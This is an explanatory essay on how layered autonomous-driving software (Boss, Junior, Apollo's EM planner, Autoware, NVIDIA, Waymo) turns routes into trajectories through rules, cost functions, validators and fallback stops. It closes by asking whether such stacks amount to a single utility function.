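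*Autonomous driving in urban environments* (Urmson et al., 2008) describes a three-layer planner of this kind on Boss, the Carnegie Mellon car that won the Urban Challenge. For each lane change, Boss calculated how much road it had left, then checked the spaces ahead of, behind and between the vehicles in the other lane. On a one-way road with several lanes, it generally took the space furthest ahead that it could reach.

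Suppose the lorry is travelling at 12 metres per second, and our car has to gain 75 metres on it to have enough room ahead. At 15 metres per second, this takes 25 seconds, but the car reaches the exit after 20. At 17 metres per second, it takes about 15 seconds and 255 metres, which leaves 45 metres for the lane change. If the speed limit allows this speed, Boss's rule would send the car ahead of the lorry. The POMDP above, with λ at 1 and no sign yet of a patient driver, would send it behind. Both methods start from the same lane request, so the request doesn't determine how the car drives.

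Some designs send the lower layers more than a lane request. Junior's route planner calculated the remaining cost to the next checkpoint from every location on the map. On ordinary roads, the car scored each short trajectory by the time it would take plus the remaining cost from its end point. A trajectory that ended past our exit would score about 60 seconds worse than one that took the exit, and the car could weigh that delay against the time lost behind slow traffic.

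Junior's route planner also accounted for the chance that a lane change would fail. Suppose each attempt to reach the exit lane has an even chance of success, and missing the exit adds 60 seconds to the trip. With one attempt, the car misses the exit half the time, for an expected delay of 30 seconds, while with three attempts it misses one time in eight, for an expected delay of 7.5 seconds. Calculations like this made Junior tend to change lanes early.

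Information sometimes has to travel upwards too. If something blocked the way out of a junction, Boss waited 15 seconds, then added a penalty to that way through and let the mission planner look for another route. The behaviour layer can also conflict with the layer below, because the motion optimiser may find no good trajectory for the chosen manoeuvre. Autoware's developers acknowledge that their behaviour layer chooses manoeuvres without the result of the motion calculation, which usually makes its choices conservative. A car may therefore miss its exit even though it could have changed lanes comfortably.

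### Rules written to serve a goal

Although a state machine only follows rules, engineers wrote those rules to serve a goal. They include a Wait state, for example, because they want cars to cross the junction safely.

The reply shows that the designers had a purpose, but that purpose need not be anywhere in the machine. Two companies might write the same stop-sign table, one to protect cyclists and the other to avoid fines, and their cars would behave identically. If the council removed the stop sign and nobody updated the map, both cars would still stop there.

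An MDP planner is also a program that follows instructions, though, and engineers also wrote its reward, so rule-following can't be the whole objection. Unlike a state machine, the planner compares actions by their predicted results. If the lorry suddenly speeds up, the planner can switch to moving in behind it without a rule for that case, whereas a state machine needs a suitable transition to do the same.

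Even this difference doesn't always show in how a car drives. For a small enough problem, engineers could solve the MDP in advance and store the best action for every state in a table. A car that looked up its actions in the table would not calculate any rewards, but it would behave exactly like one that solved the MDP on the road. If the engineers then doubled the penalty for hard braking, the car solving the MDP on the road would use the new value at its next decision, while the car with the table would drive as before until someone computed a new table.

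A set of rules can also give a strong impression of purpose. When Boss failed to move 10 metres towards its current target in 90 seconds, it chose a new one, and repeated failures led to riskier attempts. If it hadn't moved a metre in five minutes, it picked a random spot nearby and tried to drive there. An observer would reasonably have said that Boss's goal was to get through, and would have predicted its behaviour well. Junior had a rule that if it kept driving in circles without reaching a checkpoint, it skipped that checkpoint and continued with the rest of the course. The team had judged before the race that finishing mattered more than any single checkpoint, though Junior could seem to be making that judgement itself.

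## What the motion optimiser minimises

The motion optimiser minimises cost functions to turn a lane request or a rough path into an exact position for the car at each moment. A well-documented example comes from Apollo, an open-source driving platform run by the Chinese internet company Baidu. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives the formulas for the planner used in Apollo 2.0. Apollo's path planning has changed since then, so the EM planner is now a historical case.

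EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between two steps, each using the other's latest result. The planner alternates between working out where obstacles get in the car's way and optimising the car's motion around them. It also makes some decisions that other stacks make in the behaviour layer, such as which side of an obstacle to pass.

### One planning cycle

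Each cycle starts with a set of candidate lanes. For each one, the software uses the map and the route to draw a reference line, usually along the centre of the lane. In the lorry example, the candidates would be the middle lane and the exit lane. The planner then carries out the same steps for every candidate, in parallel:

1. It converts all positions into a distance along the reference line, s, and a sideways distance from it, l. In these coordinates a winding road becomes a straight strip.
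2. It marks the obstacles on the strip. For slow or oncoming vehicles, it uses the car's speeds from the previous cycle to estimate where the two will meet.
3. It searches for a rough path by dynamic programming.
4. It refines that path by quadratic programming.
5. It marks when and where other road users will block the path, on a graph of distance against time.
6. It searches for a rough speed profile by dynamic programming and refines it by quadratic programming.

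At the end, another component compares the finished trajectories and selects a lane, using their costs, the traffic regulations and the car's current state.

To find the rough path, the planner places rows of points across the road ahead and joins the points in neighbouring rows with smooth curves. Seven points in each of six rows would give 7⁶ = 117,649 possible paths. Dynamic programming stores only the best-scoring path to each point, much as Dijkstra's algorithm does for junctions, so it scores only 7 curves to the first row and 49 between each pair of neighbouring rows, or 252 in all.

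### The cost of a path

The rough search gives each path a total cost:

C_total = C_smooth + C_obs + C_guidance

The smoothness cost is

C_smooth = w₁∫f′(s)² ds + w₂∫f″(s)² ds + w₃∫f‴(s)² ds

Here f(s) is the car's sideways position at distance s along the reference line. The first derivative, f′, measures how much the car's heading differs from the lane's. The second, f″, is related to how sharply the path curves, and the third, f‴, to how quickly that curvature changes. The integrals add up the squares of these derivatives along the path, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each one adds to the total.

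The obstacle cost, C_obs, depends on the distance d between the outlines of the car and the obstacle. It is zero when d is greater than a limit d_n, and rises as d falls below d_n. If d falls below a smaller limit d_c, which includes a safety buffer, the cost jumps to a very large number.

The guidance cost is

C_guidance = ∫(f(s) − g(s))² ds

where g(s) is the path the car would ideally follow if there were no obstacles, usually the centre line. A car that stays one metre from this line for 20 metres adds 1² × 20 = 20 to the cost, while a car that stays two metres away adds 80. A further penalty applies to points outside the road.

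Suppose a badly parked car is blocking the middle of the lane, with room to pass on either side. The left path swings out wide, and the right path stays nearer the centre line but passes close to the parked car:

| | Smoothness | Obstacle | Guidance | Total | Total with guidance doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Right path | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 11 |

The planner picks the left path with the original weights, but switches to the right path if an engineer raises the guidance weight above 1.5 times its original value. The road, the parked car and the passenger's destination are the same in both cases.

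### The refinement step

The rough search can only choose among the points on its grid, so its path is rarely the best one available. Quadratic programming can adjust a path continuously, but it needs a convex set of paths, in which any blend of two permitted paths is also permitted. The paths around a parked car don't meet this condition, because the average of a path to the left and a path to the right may go straight through the car. The rough search therefore picks a side first, and quadratic programming then looks for the best path on that side.

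The refinement step minimises a different formula:

C = w₁∫f′(s)² ds + w₂∫f″(s)² ds + w₃∫f‴(s)² ds + w₄∫(f(s) − g(s))² ds

The terms resemble the earlier ones, but g(s) is now the rough path from the previous step instead of the centre line, so the last term pulls the refined path towards the rough one. Suppose the rough path passes 1.2 metres from the centre line, but 0.8 metres would be smoother. If the cost at that point is (x − 1.2)² + (x − 0.8)², where x is the distance from the centre line in metres, the cost is lowest at x = 1.0. Tripling the weight on the first term moves the minimum to x = 1.1.

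This formula has no obstacle term either. The parked car now affects the result only through the rough path and the limits on how far the path may move sideways. If the rough search left too little room for comfort, no term in the refinement step favours moving further away.

### The cost of a speed profile

Once it has a path, the planner chooses how fast to drive along it. A speed profile S(t) is the distance the car has covered by time t, so S′ is its speed, S″ its acceleration and S‴ its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The rough search minimises

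C_total = w₁∫p(S′ − V_ref) dt + w₂∫(S″)² dt + w₃∫(S‴)² dt + w₄C_obs(S)

V_ref is a reference speed based on the curvature of the path, the speed limit and other traffic regulations. The function p penalises departures from this speed, and can penalise driving too fast differently from driving too slowly. The next two terms penalise acceleration and jerk, and C_obs depends on the distances to all obstacles. The weights in this formula are separate from those in the path formula.

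The first term penalises standing still. Suppose V_ref is 15 metres per second and p squares the difference. Standing still for eight seconds then adds 15² × 8 = 1,800 before weighting, while driving at the reference speed adds nothing. The term contains only a speed and no destination, though a passenger who sees the car pull away from a junction may think it wants to get to the station.

The refinement step again follows the rough result. It minimises the squared distance from the rough speed profile, S_ref, plus the acceleration and jerk terms:

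C_total = w₁∫(S − S_ref)² dt + w₂∫(S″)² dt + w₃∫(S‴)² dt

The reference speed no longer appears, so it affects this step only through the rough profile.

Separating path from speed saves computing time but can miss the best combination. Fan and colleagues describe a car travelling at 10 metres per second towards an oncoming vehicle moving at the same speed. The planner predicts that they will meet 40 metres ahead, so it plans to move the car to the right there. The speed step then slows the car to 5 metres per second for the pass, which moves the predicted meeting point to 30 metres. The planner shifts the sideways movement to that point and calculates that the car can speed up again by the time it reaches 40 metres. The alternation produces a sensible plan in this example, but the two steps minimise different formulas, and the combined trajectory is not guaranteed to be the best under either.

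### Penalties and hard constraints

Fan and colleagues treat traffic regulations as hard constraints, but decisions to yield, overtake or squeeze past an obstacle as negotiable. In the speed step, a red light could set an upper limit on S(t). If the stop line is 45 metres ahead, every admissible profile keeps S(t) at or below 45 until the light changes. Changing the weights can affect how the car spreads its braking over those 45 metres, but cannot make it cross the line on red.

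The vehicle adds more constraints. Speed, acceleration, braking and jerk must stay within limits, and the profile must not go backwards, since reversing requires a separate planner. The new trajectory must also match the car's current position and motion.

Hard constraints can conflict. A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs to brake at an average of 2.5 metres per second squared to stop in 45 metres. If the light changes when the stop line is 25 metres away, the car needs to brake at 4.5. With a braking limit of 4, no speed profile can both stay within the limit and stop the car by the line.

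The same aim can appear as a penalty in one step and a constraint in the next. The rough search gives collisions a very large penalty. If every path on the grid collided with something, the search would still return the path with the lowest total penalty, so the planner needs a separate check to reject it. The refinement step treats the edges of the free space as limits that the path may not cross. The solver only accepts linear constraints, so the planner approximates the positions of the car's corners. Fan and colleagues estimate that this keeps the car at most 2 or 3 centimetres further from the edge than necessary if its heading is within 15 degrees of the road's.

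Designers also choose how strict a rule is. A rule that pauses a lane change whenever a vehicle is behind makes the manoeuvre safer, but in heavy traffic the car might never change lanes. Fan and colleagues call this a conflict between safety and passability, and they designed the planner with fewer fixed decisions partly to ease it.

### The planning horizon

The EM planner plans at least 8 seconds or 200 metres ahead, to leave enough room for safe manoeuvres. A full cycle takes less than 100 milliseconds on average on an industrial computer, and solving each quadratic programme takes about 3 milliseconds. By 16 May 2018, cars using the planner had driven about 68,000 kilometres in 3,380 hours, mostly in cities. This shows the method worked in real traffic, though distance alone doesn't indicate how often a safety driver had to take over.

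The exit in the lorry example is beyond the end of both an eight-second plan, which covers 120 metres, and a 200-metre plan. Extending the plan to 400 metres wouldn't be enough to make the car take the exit, because moving over would still add to the smoothness cost and no term in the formulas rewards being on the right road.

The route affects the car through the reference lines. Fan and colleagues distinguish lane changes that the routing module requests to reach the destination from those the planner makes because the car's current lane is blocked. When the planner evaluates the exit lane, g(s) runs along the centre of that lane, so driving there has a low guidance cost.

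The destination can still enter the calculation near the end of the trip. *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2018) lists the inputs to a learned cost function for Apollo's speed planning. One is a "virtual obstacle" that includes the destination of the route and works much like a stop line. The reference speed keeps the car moving towards the destination, where the optimiser stops it as it would at a red light.

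Planning is different in open spaces such as car parks. *DL-IAPS and PJSO* (2020) describes an Apollo planner for them that first sets an end position, such as a parking space, and the area in which the car may move. Autoware's parking planner also has a target position.

### Apollo's later path planner

*Optimal Vehicle Path Planning Using Quadratic Optimization for Baidu Apollo Open Platform* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a later method that Baidu released as part of Apollo. It uses a decision tree, a fixed series of rules, to choose which lanes the car may use. It then searches up to 160 metres ahead for a free corridor. At each static or slow obstacle, it tries the widest feasible gap first, and goes back to try another if that one leads to a dead end. Once it has found a corridor, it runs a quadratic programme to find the best path inside it.

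The objective in this last step penalises distance from the lane centre, sideways movement and abrupt changes in that movement. Engineers can add a term that keeps the car near the middle of the corridor. The path must stay inside the corridor, which makes avoiding static obstacles a hard constraint. The planner optimises a 150-metre path ten times a second, taking about 15 milliseconds each time. It found a path in all of the more than 200 simulated scenarios.

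Suppose this method is applied to the parked car, with a gap of 3.5 metres on the left and 2.8 metres on the right. The planner tries the left gap first, and takes it if the road beyond is clear. Doubling the weight on distance from the lane centre might move the car sideways within the left gap, but it couldn't send the car to the right. The choice of side depends on a rule for ranking gaps, whereas in the EM planner it depended on the weights. Two planners can therefore have similar cost functions, and even drive similarly, although only one uses its cost function to choose a side.

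Computing time may be one reason to use rules here. Li's master's thesis, *Control of Automated Driving in Motion Planning* (2022), reports that the EM planner's rough search is sometimes too slow to find a solution in real time. In simulation, Li cut the computing time by about two thirds by placing the search points more selectively. Baidu's engineers reported a more favourable average, but some cycles can be slower than the average.

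Apollo's code has moved further from the 2018 design. *Apollo Planning 规划模块接口调用流程图与源码分析*, a December 2025 post on the Chinese developer blog 汽车电子社区, lists four planners in the code, for lattice search, navigation, public roads and following a recorded path. None is called the EM planner. The public-road planner runs a series of separate tasks, including a path optimiser like the one Zhang and colleagues describe.

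Apollo's *Release 11.0* is mainly for vehicles used in parcel delivery, street sweeping, security patrols and campus shuttles. One of its new features is driving close to a kerb. A sweeper and a shuttle could use the same cost function but give the optimiser different guide lines, which would run along the kerb for the sweeper and down the middle of the lane for the shuttle.

### Where the weights come from

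Engineers traditionally set the weights by hand. They choose a set, run it through thousands of simulated scenarios, test it on the road, and adjust it when the car drives badly. Fan, Xia and colleagues explain that this gets harder as a car has to handle more situations. A weight that works on a motorway may make the car too timid in a crowded street, and each correction requires another round of tests.

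Their alternative uses inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with examples of behaviour and looks for a reward or cost function under which those examples score well. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward.

The system recorded human drivers and generated random trajectories for the same scenes. It trained a small neural network to give the human's trajectory a better score than the random ones. It compared trajectories only within the same scene, because a good trajectory in a traffic jam is very different from a good one on an open motorway. The network used 21 measurements, such as speed, jerk and distance to the nearest obstacle, and also learned how much weight to give each moment of the eight-second plan.

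Suppose a human driver in the parked car example takes the right path. With the original weights, that path scores 9 and the left path scores 8, so the ranking is wrong. Raising the guidance weight above 1.5 times its original value would correct it, but so would lowering the obstacle weight below three quarters of its original value. This one choice doesn't show whether the driver cares a lot about staying near the centre of the lane or doesn't mind passing close to parked cars. More examples can help separate these explanations, as long as the two measurements don't always change together.

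Fan, Xia and colleagues trained the network on more than 1,000 hours of driving and about 2.8 billion random trajectories. They compared it with a second network that learned to tell human trajectories from random ones without comparing them scene by scene. Both avoided every collision in more than 3,400 simulated cases. The first kept the car's forward acceleration and braking within the set limit 99.3 per cent of the time, and the second 86.8 per cent. Cars using the learned function then drove more than 25,000 miles on the road. The comparison doesn't show how much better the method is than careful hand tuning, because both functions were learned.

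*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to interactions with other drivers. The system generates several trajectories for the car, predicts how other road users would respond to each, and scores the results with a function learned from human driving. It selected plans close to those of human drivers, and did better than a version whose predictions did not account for the car's plan.

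Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which can learn the cost weights from human driving, assumes that people usually choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones. In its standard form, the probability of a choice is proportional to e^(−cost). If the left path has a cost of 8 and the alternative has a cost of 9, a driver would take the left path about 73 per cent of the time. Doubling all the weights would raise the costs to 16 and 18, and the probability to 88 per cent. The overall scale of the weights therefore matters when the system learns from people, but not when the planner picks the path with the lowest cost.

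Even when the system learns from people, engineers still decide what it measures and whose driving it copies. If the recorded drivers regularly passed too close to cyclists, the system would tend to treat that distance as acceptable. Hu and colleagues' review of research up to August 2025 discusses planners that adapt to individual users or tune themselves. In such a car, the trade-off between comfort and delay might change from one passenger to the next, even if both were going to the station.

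### Is this the car's utility function?

These formulas can reasonably be called preferences. They assign numbers to alternatives, the planner picks alternatives with low numbers, and changing a weight changes how the car drives. They also contain trade-offs, so an engineer can calculate how much extra jerk the planner will allow to stay further from an obstacle, which isn't possible with a simple state machine.

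The first difficulty is deciding which formula to call the utility function. The EM planner minimises four formulas for each lane, and the refinement formulas treat the results of the rough search as targets. The best refinement of a rough path may not be the best path by the original standard. A final component then compares lanes using both costs and rules.

The formulas can also assign different costs to the same movement with the same consequences, depending on the reference line. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres apart and the car drives along the centre of the exit lane for 120 metres. Its guidance cost is zero when measured from the exit lane's reference line, but 3.5² × 120 = 1,470 when measured from the middle lane's. One could treat the reference line as an input to the utility function, but then much of the car's apparent goal comes from the component that supplies the line.

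Minimising the cost of each short plan also doesn't minimise the cost of the whole trip. A car stuck behind a tractor might incur a cost of 2 units for every second it drives below the reference speed. Overtaking would add 10 units, and the car would need five seconds to get past and back up to speed. Over an eight-second plan, following the tractor costs 16 units and overtaking costs 10 + 5 × 2 = 20, so the car stays behind. If nothing changes, every later planning cycle produces the same result. After a minute, the car has accumulated a cost of 120 units, compared with 20 if it had overtaken at the start.

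Engineers can reduce this problem by adding an estimate of the cost remaining after the plan ends, as Junior's team did for travel cost. The EM planner's published formulas have no such term, so they describe preferences about how to drive for the next few seconds along a line that another component has chosen.

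## Controllers, safety checks and emergency stops

The motion optimiser's trajectory is a list of positions and speeds that the feedback controller has to make the vehicle follow. Other components can reject the trajectory before it reaches the controller, or replace it with a stop.

### The feedback controller

Autoware's controller receives target points 0.1 seconds apart. A simple law for following their speeds is

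a = a_ref + k(v_ref − v)

Here v_ref and a_ref are the speed and acceleration in the trajectory for this moment, v is the measured speed, and a is the acceleration the controller commands. An engineer sets k, which determines how strongly the controller responds to a speed error. Suppose the trajectory has a constant speed of 15 metres per second, but a hill has slowed the car to 14.4. If k is 0.5 per second, the controller commands an acceleration of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 metres per second squared. As the car speeds up, the error and the commanded acceleration both shrink.

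If the slope keeps slowing the car by 0.1 metres per second squared, the speed settles at 14.8 metres per second, where the requested acceleration offsets the slope. Engineers often correct this by adding a term that grows for as long as the error lasts. A steering law can likewise set an angle proportional to the car's sideways distance from the path. Some controllers instead minimise a penalty for tracking error and abrupt steering over the next second or two.

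In all of these designs, the controller measures the error against a reference that comes from the layers above. If a planner sends a new trajectory that ends in a stop, v_ref falls to zero and the same formula brakes the car. The reference is a represented goal, like the thermostat's 21 °C, but the layers above replace it several times a second. The Autoware project acknowledges that separating planning from control makes it difficult for planners to account for the vehicle's dynamics. A planner may therefore send a trajectory with a bend that the tyres can't manage on a wet road. The controller would steer as hard as its limits allow, but it couldn't switch to an easier road.

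### Checking a finished trajectory

A validator is a component that checks a finished trajectory and can reject it. Autoware keeps its validator independent of the planning modules, so that developers can change those modules and still have a minimum level of safety. Autoware's *Planning Validator* lists four groups of checks:

- how old the trajectory is
- whether its shape is valid
- whether it leads to a collision at a junction
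- whether it leads to a collision with a vehicle behind

The shape checks mostly catch software faults. According to Autoware's *Trajectory Checker*, a trajectory fails by default if two neighbouring points are more than 100 metres apart. It also fails if, near the car, it has jumped too far from the previous trajectory.

By default, the package's validator passes an invalid trajectory on unchanged and reports an error, leaving the response to another component. Developers can make it repeat the last valid trajectory instead, and one setting adds a soft stop. The default braking for that stop is 1 metre per second squared, so a car travelling at 15 metres per second would need at least 112 metres to stop. That braking may be fine if a planner fails on a clear road, but it is far too gentle if a lorry has stopped 50 metres ahead.

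The validator receives the route as an input, but none of its four groups of checks concerns progress along it, so a trajectory that kept the car at the kerb indefinitely could pass every check.

### Several planners and one selector

A validator of this kind would have a larger role in Autoware 2.0's design, which Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* calls the generator-selector architecture. A generator is any module that proposes trajectories, such as the rule-based planning stack or a trained neural network. The selector has a safety gate, which removes unacceptable proposals, and a ranker, which scores the rest. The controller then follows the proposal with the highest score.

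Most of this is not yet running. Release 2.0.0 uses one generator at a time. The default is the rule-based stack, but a developer can choose a learned planner called the Diffusion Planner instead. Trajectories from either planner go through the planning validator. The code for the selector exists, but the release doesn't launch it.

Autoware's *Detailed architectural interface* explains that developers need the gate because they can't easily verify a neural network's output. The built-in checks cover the vehicle's physical limits, map boundaries the car must not cross, traffic lights and crosswalks. The ranker's score depends on how risky a trajectory is, which generator proposed it, and any quality measures developers add.

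Suppose the selector has three trajectories for handling the lorry in the exit lane, two from the learned planner and one from a simple backup planner. It scores each trajectory as 10 minus its risk level, and subtracts another 3 from the backup planner's score.

| Proposal | Generator | Safety gate | Risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move ahead of the lorry | Learned | Removed: exceeds the vehicle's limits | – | – |
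| Move in behind the lorry | Learned | Passed | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in lane | Backup | Passed | 1 | 6 |

The selector picks the trajectory behind the lorry. If the learned planner had proposed staying in lane, that trajectory would have scored 9 and won, although the car would have moved in the same way. A utility function over outcomes would give two identical trips the same score, whichever software proposed them. The ranker does optimise an objective, but part of that objective expresses how far the engineers trust each planner.

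The gate's checks, by contrast, are hard constraints. If the gate removed all three candidates, the ranker would have nothing to choose from, and some other component would have to stop the car.

### NVIDIA's arbitration layer

Waymo also has an onboard layer that validates trajectories. NVIDIA has described a car with two complete driving stacks, a design that Matt Cragun, a product director at the company, presented at a conference in Japan on 29 September 2026. According to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a classical stack and a reasoning stack each generate a trajectory, and an arbitration layer evaluates both in real time and selects one.

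The reasoning stack would use a model from NVIDIA's Alpamayo family, which can plan a manoeuvre and write out reasons for it. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces a version small enough to run in a car. This version uses camera images and navigation instructions to produce a trajectory in 160 to 190 milliseconds. A car at 15 metres per second travels 2.4 to 2.9 metres in that time. In August 2026, NVIDIA expected the first production cars with models derived from Alpamayo in late 2026 or early 2027 (*LLM Info*, 2026).

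NVIDIA's other descriptions suggest that the learned stack normally drives and the classical stack is a fallback. NVIDIA says that its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses a learned model for "core driving" and a parallel classical stack for redundancy and guardrails. A diagram in NVIDIA's brief on its safety system, Halos, shows either a validated plan from the learned model or a fallback plan going to the controls. In January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns the car to "a simpler, safer guardrail system" if confidence is low (TechInformed, 2026).

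None of these descriptions gives the formula for choosing between the trajectories, and whether the layer has anything like a goal depends partly on that formula. Suppose a street market has closed half the road. The reasoning stack proposes following a marshal's hand signals through the gap, with a confidence of 0.8, while the classical stack proposes stopping at the barrier. An arbiter that requires a confidence of 0.9 would stop the car however long the detour was. An arbiter that also scored progress would be weighing the passenger's trip, and might send the car through the gap if the detour were long enough.

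### The minimal-risk manoeuvre

Sometimes the car has no acceptable plan for continuing, for example because a sensor has failed or the car has met conditions its developers did not design it for. If a driver is supervising, the software can return control to them. NVIDIA's safety report sets a stricter requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, which must continue to operate safely after a failure and reach a minimal-risk condition. That condition is usually being stopped somewhere reasonably safe, and the manoeuvre that gets the car there is called a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

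The best place to stop depends on what has gone wrong. A car travelling at 15 metres per second can stop in its own lane within about 56 metres by braking at 2 metres per second squared. Driving to a hard shoulder 300 metres ahead at 10 metres per second takes 30 seconds. Continuing to the shoulder may be safer than standing in traffic if a camera on one side has failed, but it may not be if the brakes are failing.

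During the manoeuvre, the car's software represents a goal, which is the place where the car should stop. The software may still store the passenger's destination, as Autoware does during an emergency route, but the destination has no effect on where the car pulls over.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights on major roads. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's robotaxis were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars occasionally requested confirmation before crossing, and the power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Waymo acknowledges that the resulting delays added to congestion in some cases.

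Fortune (2025) reported that cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and cited a local newspaper's description of blocked intersections. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that the taxis froze and caused traffic jams. Waymo's account doesn't include how many cars were stuck or for how long.

A normally harmless rule could have this effect if requests arrived faster than Waymo could answer them. Suppose Waymo could answer 20 requests a minute and the cars sent 25. After 20 minutes, 100 requests would be waiting, and a new one would take five minutes to reach the front. Each car would be following the same rule as on an ordinary day, when the answer might come within seconds.

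As the power cut continued, Waymo paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park so it could return them to its depots in waves. The company says this avoided adding to the congestion or obstructing emergency vehicles. According to Fortune, Waymo also said that most active trips finished before the cars parked or returned.

Waymo doesn't describe any of this as a minimal-risk manoeuvre, and the stops had different causes. The cars at the junctions were waiting for an answer, while the cars that parked later were following an instruction from the company. In both cases, a car could have a passenger and a destination and still not drive there, so reaching the destination didn't rank above everything else.

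The 7,000 crossings show that the cars usually continued. They stopped when particular conditions applied, which is weaker evidence about their priorities than a general preference for stopping would be. The stops therefore don't establish that safety ranked above everything else, especially since a car standing in a junction can itself create dangers.

### Influence without a goal

A safety gate tests each trajectory and removes the ones that fail, much as a height barrier at the entrance to a car park keeps out tall vans. Over a year the barrier may change where hundreds of people park, and the owner may have installed it to protect the ceiling, but the barrier itself has no target and doesn't compare alternatives. A safety gate can be much more sophisticated than the barrier and still influence the car in the same way.

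Even a strict gate depends on other components for its options. If it removes every proposal except "stop", the car stops just as if the gate had chosen to, but another component had to propose stopping. If the planners offered only three trajectories through a red light, the gate could reject all three but couldn't produce a fourth. A planner with the goal of stopping safely would search for somewhere to stop, and would search again if a van took the space. The gate can't find another way to the same result, even when no later component can override it. How a group behaves when several of its members hold vetoes is a separate question with its own theory.

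### Could safety and arrival be two terms of one objective?

All these stops are also compatible with the view that the car has a single goal. People who want to reach the station also want to survive the trip, and they wait at junctions without giving up either aim. The car might similarly minimise one cost function with terms for delay and danger. It would stop whenever the danger term was large enough, and we would not need to describe safety as overruling the destination.

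Here is an objective of that kind:

cost = 0.2 × further delay in seconds + 1,000,000 × probability of a crash

Suppose crossing a dark junction without confirmation has a 1 in 20,000 chance of a crash, and confirmation would remove that risk. Crossing now has an expected penalty of 50 units. If the expected wait for confirmation is 30 seconds, the penalty for waiting is 6 units, so the car waits. If the expected wait is ten minutes, the penalty is 120 units, so the car crosses. The two penalties are equal at 250 seconds. If the chance of a crash doubles, the switching point doubles to 500 seconds.

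In the same situation, a car with a veto such as "don't cross without confirmation" stays where it is however long it expects to wait. An experimenter could tell the two kinds of car apart by keeping the danger constant and increasing the expected delay. If the car eventually crosses, delay must have some influence on the decision.

However, a timeout, like the ones Boss used when it was stuck, could produce the same result. To distinguish a rule such as "cross after five minutes" from a trade-off, the experimenter would have to change the danger as well. A car with a timeout would still cross after five minutes, but if it used the cost function above, the switching point would move.

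The power cut was an imperfect version of this experiment because the results fit both a veto and a trade-off between delay and danger. The waits grew longer and some cars stayed put, as they would under a veto. But a car that weighed delay against danger might also have stayed if it had no information about the backlog and estimated that a reply would come within seconds. Waymo's remedy fits both explanations too. The company said it would give its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross "more decisively". This could lower a car's estimate of the danger, or it could change only the conditions under which the car has to send a request.

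Waymo's staff weighed the two aims against each other. They introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during early deployment, and after the power cut they decided to adapt the checks to a larger fleet. But a car can follow the revised rule without weighing the aims itself, just as Junior could follow its merging thresholds.

Even a careful road test may not show whether a car puts a very large weight on a crash or has a veto. If the weight were a thousand times larger, the switching point in the first example would be 250,000 seconds, or nearly three days, which is longer than any passenger would wait. Engineers with access to the software could find out by doubling the weight on delay and checking whether the switching point moves. For one version of Autoware's selector, the list of inputs is enough to tell. Autoware's *Trajectory Selector* lists as inputs the proposed trajectories,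 the map, the car's motion, the predicted movements of other road users and the traffic lights. The list includes neither the route nor any measure of delay, so a longer wait cannot make a rejected trajectory pass.

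## Whether the layers add up to one utility function

A car could act as if it maximised a single quantity even though no component computes that quantity. Decision theorists attribute utility functions to people in this way. According to *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, an agent doesn't need precise numbers for its beliefs and desires. If its preferences satisfy certain conditions, an observer can represent it as having such numbers. The choices of a modular stack might therefore fit one utility function even though its layers use separate formulas.

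### The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions

LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* lists the four conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern placed on preferences between gambles. In plain words, they are:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be arriving on time, B arriving a minute late and C a crash. There must then be a chance of crashing so small that the car would accept it to save the minute.
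- Independence: mixing the same third possibility into two gambles, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better. A car that prefers the bridge to the tunnel should still prefer it if either trip has a 10 per cent chance of cancellation.

An agent that meets all four always prefers the gamble with the highest expected value of some utility function.

To apply the axioms of utility theory to a stack, we have to decide what its preferences are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) distinguishes two readings. Many economists treat preferences as patterns of choice, which makes completeness automatic if the agent has to choose something. Most philosophers treat them as judgements that explain choices, and an agent may have no judgement about some pairs of options. A moving car always does something, so it satisfies completeness on the first reading.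 It may fail on the second, since a stack can run for years without any component comparing a minute's delay with a hard brake. The case for a single utility function is therefore stronger on the first reading.

### When layered planning gives the best trip

Dividing the work between layers doesn't by itself prevent them from pursuing one objective. Suppose that every layer uses the same cost, and that the cost of a trip is the sum of the costs of its parts. Suppose also that each layer receives the exact lowest cost of everything that can follow its own plan. A planner with an eight-second horizon can then minimise

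cost of the next eight seconds + lowest remaining cost from the end point

and its choices will produce the cheapest complete trip. Any trip consists of a first part and a remainder, and the second term already contains the best remainder for each end point. Dijkstra's algorithm can store a single number for each junction for the same reason.

This changes what the car stuck behind a tractor does. Over eight seconds, following cost 16 units and overtaking cost 20, so the car stayed behind. But a plan to follow ends with the tractor still in front, and getting past it will cost 20 units. Adding that brings the cost of following to 16 + 20 = 36, while overtaking still costs 20, so the car overtakes at once.

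In a stack like this, the layers would just be a way to organise one calculation. If the software also averaged costs over uncertain outcomes, the car would satisfy all four conditions, and its utility function would be the negative of the trip's cost. Exact values are difficult to get because the remaining cost before the exit depends on the car's lane and speed and on the gap beside the lorry. Even Junior's map of remaining costs had only one value for each location, whether or not there was a lorry alongside.

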